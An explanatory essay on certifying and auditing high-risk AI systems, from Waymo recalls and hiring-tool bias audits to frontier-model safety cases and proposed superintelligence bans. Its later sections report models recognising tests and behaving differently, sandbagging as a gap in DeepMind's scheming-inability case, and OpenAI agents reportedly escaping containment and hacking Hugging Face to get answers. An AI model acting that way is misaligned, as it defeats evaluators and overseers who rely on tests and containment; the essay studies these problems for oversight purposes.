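When a fault is frequent, investigators can quickly check whether a repair has worked. The 12 citations came over seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. If the fault had continued at that rate, the chance of two school weeks passing without a citation would have been less than 5%. But violations continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the company finished installing the fix.

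On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the fix was supposedly complete. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. Several months without a citation suggest that the problem has become rarer, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it.

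Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison helps assess whether the cars do more harm than people, but it leaves out how quickly a software change affects the whole fleet. A company can correct thousands of cars within two weeks, whereas a person who learns to stop properly improves only their own driving. A faulty release can also introduce a new danger into every car almost at once. Zhao and colleagues have extended their method to new software versions, but assessors must first state how they believe the change affects the failure rate. Anyone confident that the August release would be at least as safe as the previous one would have been wrong about school buses.

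### Uses where counting failures does not work

Driving suits this kind of testing unusually well because everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, serious crashes rarely go unnoticed, and most road users aren't trying to cause one. Many other high-risk uses lack at least one of these conditions.

People can't count a model's errors when they disagree about the right answers. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, disagreed about which welfare applications deserved an investigation. If officials label 5% of cases wrongly, a perfect model will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, and a test against those labels can't show that any model's true error rate is one in 1,000. More test cases don't help, because their labels will have the same kind of errors.

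Some failures are never discovered. An employer that uses software to reject applicants doesn't find out which of them would have done the job well. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure if every failure becomes known, but about 3/(*pd*) trials without a known failure if only a fraction *d* does. If one wrongful rejection in 100 leads to a successful complaint, the test has to be 100 times as long. If none does, the absence of successful complaints is no evidence that wrongful rejections are rare, however long the test runs.

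Random testing also fails when an intelligent opponent is looking for weaknesses. Suppose a filter lets through one fraudulent payment in a million, which would look excellent in random testing. A criminal who can try a million variations automatically has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it and sell it to others. The failure rate in use depends on how hard people look for a weakness, so an estimate from ordinary traffic doesn't apply. Companies can hire experts to attack the filter and measure how long they take to break it, but the result applies only to those experts, with the tools and time they had.

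The method is least useful when a single failure would be irreversible, because it depends on surviving failures and learning from them. A government might want software to decide whether a missile warning is real, and accept no more than a 1% chance of a disastrous mistake in 50 years. That allows about one mistake in 5,000 years, so by the rule of three the software would have to run for 15,000 years without one. Engineers could simulate that many years of warnings in an afternoon, but the simulation would include only the kinds of false alarm they had thought of. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

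## Whether certifiers can be relied on

Testing can't show that rare failures are absent, so a certificate for a high-risk system also depends on an assessor's judgement of the system's design, documents and maker. Assessors can misjudge these through incompetence, and the usual commercial arrangement gives them reasons to be lenient.

### Why assessors may be lenient

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers want to see a certificate. The company chooses and pays the assessor. If one firm rejects a fifth of the products it examines and another rejects hardly any, the company will probably hire the lenient firm, unless its customers know the difference. Standards can fall without bribery, because an assessor who wants next year's contract can settle doubtful points in the client's favour.

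The assessor also relies on the client to select the documents, supply the test data and explain how the software works, and can't ask about a feature without knowing it exists. Written requirements make this worse because they tend to cover things that can be documented. Assessors will easily agree on whether a company has a testing procedure, but they may disagree about whether its tests are any good. A company with a poor product can therefore do well in an assessment if its documents are excellent.

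The applicants whom the software rejects are not party to the contract, so they can't choose or dismiss the assessor, and most will never learn its name. An assessor that wants to keep a good reputation has some reason to protect them, but only if somebody is likely to discover a bad certificate.

The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues measured the effect of these incentives in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,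 and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show which mattered most, but it is strong evidence that the incentives distort audits and that regulators can reduce the distortion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airliners later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

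The MAX had a new software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a faulty sensor triggered MCAS in both accidents. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it.

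The FAA let authorised Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities reviewed the process in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Most aviation regulators delegate work in this way, and the panel did not object to it as long as the regulator supervises it properly. But the FAA's supervising office had too few experienced engineers, and its "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, a flight control function, meant that it could not independently judge Boeing's work on it.

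Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but didn't update all the certification documents. The pilots' manual also left out how MCAS worked, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need didn't fully understand it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to a fault immediately. The House report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took about 10 seconds to respond, and Boeing classed the result as catastrophic.

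According to Business Jet Traveler, an aviation magazine, one of the authorised Boeing employees raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) identified "inherent conflicts of interest" in these jobs, since the employees served the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. The international panel reported signs of undue pressure on them.

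Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's Democratic staff replied in their report that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the rules to be fundamentally flawed. Their charge that Boeing had captured its regulator is both a political and a factual judgement. The JATR panel was more cautious, but agreed that compliance doesn't guarantee safety when complex systems interact in ways the rule-makers didn't foresee. It found, for example, that Boeing had followed the procedure for changing an existing design, but that the procedure didn't require an analysis of every interaction across the whole aircraft.

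The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. The *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the reliance on one sensor and MCAS's repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they show a dangerously steep angle. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and made it unlawful for supervisors to interfere with those employees.

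These reforms didn't solve every problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had refitted it without four bolts. Nobody died. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that no authority had approved for medical use. Surgeons put PIP implants into more than 300,000 women worldwide. Bruce Keogh's review for the British government (2012) found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

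TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined a design file that named an approved gel. It had no duty to test finished implants routinely. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and the records of its purchase. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

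Boeing's regulator had an incomplete description of the aircraft. TÜV had a complete description of an implant, but PIP was mostly making a different one. An honest and competent assessor could have approved the same documents. Uncovering the fraud required opening an implant or comparing the amount of approved gel PIP had bought with the number of implants it had sold.

A German patient sued TÜV, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to act on any sign that a device might not comply. It left compensation to national law, so whether patients could recover money from TÜV depended partly on where they sued. A German court then rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

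The EU's medical device law of 2017 requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, and to test samples. Governments also made every notified body apply again for approval, and many gave up the work. The rest couldn't meet demand, so in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. Stricter supervision probably made certificates more reliable, but also harder to get.

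### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City passed the first law that requires outside audits of commercial AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, race and combination of the two. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares how often members of each group score above the median. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

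The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules another conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. If two companies use the same software, only the one that gives its output more weight may have to commission an audit.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each website, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

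The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided the law didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption. One employer said it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs, so the law changed at least some behaviour.

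Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit, while the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the researchers found were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level.

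### What the published audits measure

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 50 are women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate is really 30% (45 of 150) and their ratio is 0.6. If all 50 are women whom it advanced, the rate is 63% (95 of 150) and the ratio is 1.27. On the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been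 below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios might still have been below 0.8.

Employers may also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool, so an employer's audit can include few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, as in 16% of the audit reports. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so those audits didn't measure how the tool treats real people.

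The law leaves many such choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the software usually belongs to a vendor, which may not want it inspected.

Even a perfect bias audit needn't test whether the tool can identify good employees. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would advance about half of every group, and with enough applicants its impact ratios would all be close to 1. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that vendors use bias audits as a selling point while avoiding independent tests of whether their products predict job performance. He cites a video interview tool that gave the same candidate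 much higher scores when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A law may reasonably deal only with discrimination, but an employer who treats the audit as evidence that the software works has misunderstood what the audit measures.

### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings on the law's first two years. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had posted something, so the review couldn't detect companies that ignored the law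 entirely.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits. The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to investigate all the possible violations.

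Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new analytics division, and that its priorities include algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The city's supervision of its own AI has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that a separate state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

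### The same problems in the EU scheme

For most of the high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, makers assess their own systems. They therefore cannot shop for a lenient assessor, but no outside assessor checks their work either. Whether their declarations are reliable will depend on the authorities that can inspect the systems afterwards. New York's experience suggests that these authorities need staff who can find faults in technical documents.

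The EU law is stronger than New York's in some respects. It covers a system's data quality, accuracy and risks as well as discrimination. Most makers of listed systems will also have to register them in a public database, which should make it easier to see who accepts that the rules apply to them. But makers can still decide for themselves that an exemption covers their system, as employers in New York do.

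Because only one technical standard had been finished by October 2026, makers and assessors have more room to interpret the requirements in their own favour. That standard covers quality management, which is also what TÜV certified at PIP.

Outside assessors would have difficulties too. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) used a catalogue published by the German research organisation Fraunhofer to try to certify EmoPy, an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. They could read all the code, but no team still maintained the program, so they had to rely on old documents and answers from its original developers. They found the catalogue useful for organising the work but cumbersome. An ordinary applicant would have staff to answer questions, but those staff would have an interest in the result.

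The EU may not have enough good assessors. Raposo, a legal scholar, complains that few are competent. This is a judgement rather than a survey finding, but the shortage of medical device assessors after the PIP scandal makes it plausible.

### What aviation shows

People who trust certification can reply that flying became extremely safe under a system with all these conflicts of interest. The JATR panel reported a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the five years before its review. In the United States, one airline passenger had died in more than 10 years. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people and ended that run, but airliners remain very safe. This record would be hard to explain if paying for one's own assessment made certificates worthless.

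Certification doesn't deserve all the credit, however. Aviation has other ways to discover and correct a certifier's mistakes, and AI has only some of them:

| In aviation | Driverless cars in the United States | Hiring and welfare software |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators study serious accidents | The NTSB can do this | No comparable specialist body |
| Companies must report accidents and serious faults | Companies must report certain crashes | In the EU, makers must report serious incidents from December 2027 |
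| Victims or their families can sue | Yes | Yes, but many never learn that software harmed them |
| Designs stay stable, and changes need approval | Companies update the software often | Depends on the product and the contract |
| A regulator can ground a fleet | Regulators can order recalls or suspend permits | EU data protection authorities can ban unlawful processing |

These safeguards also depend on people using them. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches would cut power to the part MCAS was moving. After landing, the captain reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had used those switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

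The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground aircraft. Nine days after the first crash, it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, but let the MAX keep flying. That December, its own analysts estimated that the uncorrected fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash. It acted faster in 2024, grounding 171 aircraft the day after the panel blew out.

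When a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people, nothing forces anyone to look for the cause, as a crash would, because each person receives an ordinary rejection letter.

Liability law has a similar gap. The EU's new product liability law applies to software sold from 9 December 2026, and lets people claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data without proving that the maker was negligent. It doesn't cover discrimination, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant must therefore find out that this happened and then rely on other laws.

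A regulator could gather some of the missing evidence itself by sending hiring tools pairs of invented applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name. Researchers have long used this method to detect discrimination by human employers, and it doesn't depend on the maker's documents or on complaints.

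## Certifying general-purpose frontier models, or banning the most capable

The uses of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, are much harder to specify than those of a mammogram reader. One customer may use a model to write banking software while another uses it to summarise patients' files.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It doesn't require a conformity assessment for the model itself, but makers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, such as a welfare-scoring tool, must still assess that system.

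### What makes these models hard to certify

A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so an assessor can't list the mistakes that matter or the people they would hurt. The model's answers to exam questions are a poor guide to how it will handle hospital records, and nobody could test every use millions of customers might think of.

Makers also change their models often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company adjusts the model or the software around it, or if people start using the model differently.

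Some abilities are discovered only after release, when users write better instructions, connect the model to new tools or have many copies work together. If the maker publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can also remove its safeguards, and the original's certificate is then little guide to how the altered copy will behave.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The safety report, or system card, that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 found more signs of such recognition than before, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the outside testers Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because its frequent remarks that it might be in a test made them doubt that their results would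 mean much.

Car regulators have faced this problem before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn in training to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. Assessors can make their tests more realistic, but no tester wants to give a model a real opportunity to do serious damage.

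### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues called *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerned scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least a basic awareness of what it is and where it is running.
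2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of awareness.

If both are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims. DeepMind therefore avoided the harder task of proving the aims are good.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. They worked through the logic step by step, drew up their own list of routes to severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-arguments.

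The first premise depends on the claim that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system whose controls had failed was enough to cause the harm, without any stealth.

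The Knight Capital case is weaker than it looks, because the loss fell short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, while a saboteur has to hide an intention. But a saboteur who can pass off one bad change as an honest mistake needs much less stealth than the safety case assumes.

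The second premise has a more important gap. The tests measured how Gemini behaved on set tasks, but the claim is that it lacks a dangerous ability. A model can fail a test because it can't do the task, because the test doesn't bring the ability out, or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini didn't reliably show such stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack this stealth in real use.

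Barrett and colleagues didn't put numbers on this, but an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and that a model without it fails the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the assessor's confidence that the ability is absent from 50% to 95%. If a model with the ability would fail 60% of the time, because the tests are narrow or it holds back, confidence rises only to 61%. More tests of the same kind won't help much, since the model can fail all of them for the same reason.

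Other gaps would be easier to fix. DeepMind's paper doesn't define severe harm or make clear whether the claim covers only the model or also the tools and memory people attach to it. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case also needs a condition for when it stops being valid, because it depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to improve some of them.

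The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard required for deployment. They praised the company for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests, and attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field. The missing definitions matter less if the paper was only research, but the gap between behaviour and ability remains either way. The reviewers concluded that tests of behaviour alone can't justify deploying a model that could do severe harm.

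### Building the safety case from the start

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain why testing alone falls short of what other industries expect. They think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out most of the method. In frontier safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they have found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test planes before release, but a plane is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it.

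Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start listing hazards before training, then remove each hazard where they can, reduce its likelihood or severity where they can't, and record the residual risk. A named person would have to accept that risk or pay for more precautions. This work would continue until the developer retires the model.

One example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The model gets this knowledge from its training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this sometimes fails, so they also train it to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone still has to accept both the remaining risk and the possibility that the refusal training made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

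The paper also cites work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used this last kind of training to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Bronson Schoen and colleagues reported that work in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and found that awareness of being tested made the models behave better. Part of the drop may therefore not carry over to ordinary use, so a developer can't simply use "under 1%" as the residual risk.

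The method is hard to apply to the largest harms. Engineers usually multiply a harm's probability by its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would seem to be infinite. They suggest the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets developers stop when another precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. This rule doesn't solve the problem on its own, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution is too expensive, including never building the model. Their worked example is only an illustration, and they accept that frontier AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive their requirements.

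### Four levels of audit

Outsiders can check how a company designed a model only if the company lets them in. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors should examine whole companies, including models that only employees use, and state how much confidence each audit deserves. They define four levels:

| Level | What auditors would have | What they could miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
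|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, and some internal information | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months, with partial access to models' internals, company records and staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
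| 3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and decision | Very sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI now and level 2 soon for the leading companies. A level 1 auditor mostly takes the company's word and might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, use the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and compare written policies with what staff do. Level 2 would answer several of the criticisms of DeepMind's safety case, but it still assumes that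 the company isn't actively deceiving the auditors.

The upper two levels drop that assumption, and the tools they need are not ready. Auditors would need to account for all of a company's computing power, so that a secret training run would show up as a gap. Level 4 adds records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. One system lets outsiders test a model while both sides keep their secrets, but it has so far run only on small models that were not in commercial use. People with the right expertise are also scarce, and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to provide the money. The dates in the table for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

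At every level, a finding would come with conditions, such as the version of the model and its safety settings, and would lapse when they changed. Experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. If the threshold is low, a company that updates its model every week might never hold a valid finding for long.

### The Paris Call

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A smaller group signed a voluntary declaration in November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

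The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by the Dutch government, includes a promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format unless they are sensitive. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, and all sides promise to share warnings about serious incidents.

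The declaration commits its signatories to independent evaluation, but developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already gives an outside tester a few weeks with each new model could sign without changing anything, so the promise may amount to no more than a level 1 audit. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

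The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and is still open to others. The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc reported on the declaration. It therefore doesn't bind the company whose safety case the reviewers examined.

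### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Some people think nobody should build the most capable systems while assurance is this weak. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

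This is a presumptive objection, because the ban would end once the conditions were met. But the statement requires public support as well as safety, so even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would remain forbidden if most people didn't want it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter proposal on 3 September 2026. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before public deployment. Violators could face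 up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

The pause is presumptive, since developers could resume work under the new rules. The permanent ban is categorical in form, because it would cover even a superintelligence that worked perfectly. But its sponsors mostly argue for it by saying that companies are building machines people can't control, which is an objection to systems that go wrong. A fully categorical argument would hold that people should govern themselves even if a machine could reliably govern them better.

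The strongest case for prohibition is that tests can't show that a dangerous ability is absent, and testers can learn from failures only if they survive them. If a system could escape human control for good, its developer would have to be right the first time, relying on evidence that reviewers consider weak even for a 2025 model. Tests can also cause harm themselves. Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People discovered the incident and the harm was limited, but OpenAI's containment was supposed to prevent such an escape.

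Some employees of AI companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### Objections to a ban

Opponents object first to the bill's definitions. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has such traits. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the main definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad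 range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models already match people at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how broad a range is enough.

Supporters can answer that a law against dangerous abilities should catch the systems that have them. But a regulator would have to identify those systems using the same tests that can't prove an ability is absent, so a ban on abilities needs reliable assessment as much as a certificate does. Lawmakers could instead limit the computing power companies use for training, which is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing power.

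Another difficulty is that developers elsewhere could carry on if only the United States stopped. Casar acknowledged that some critics oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Countries that distrust one another would also want proof that the others had stopped. Brundage and colleagues designed their level 4 audits partly for agreements between the United States and China, but those audits aren't feasible yet.

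A permanent ban would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases that people have failed to cure. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he hoped the technology would bring medical breakthroughs. Specialised systems may produce many of these, but nobody knows how many. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepts that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

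Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose another approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will be limited in speed by how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer from an AI-assisted cyberattack, whichever model the attackers use.

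Resilience has the advantage of not depending on the model having been tested correctly. It helps most against harms that arrive gradually or that a society can recover from. If a single system could overwhelm every defence at once, a hospital's backup procedures would help little, so people who fear that outcome will also want limits on development.

### What evidence could change their minds

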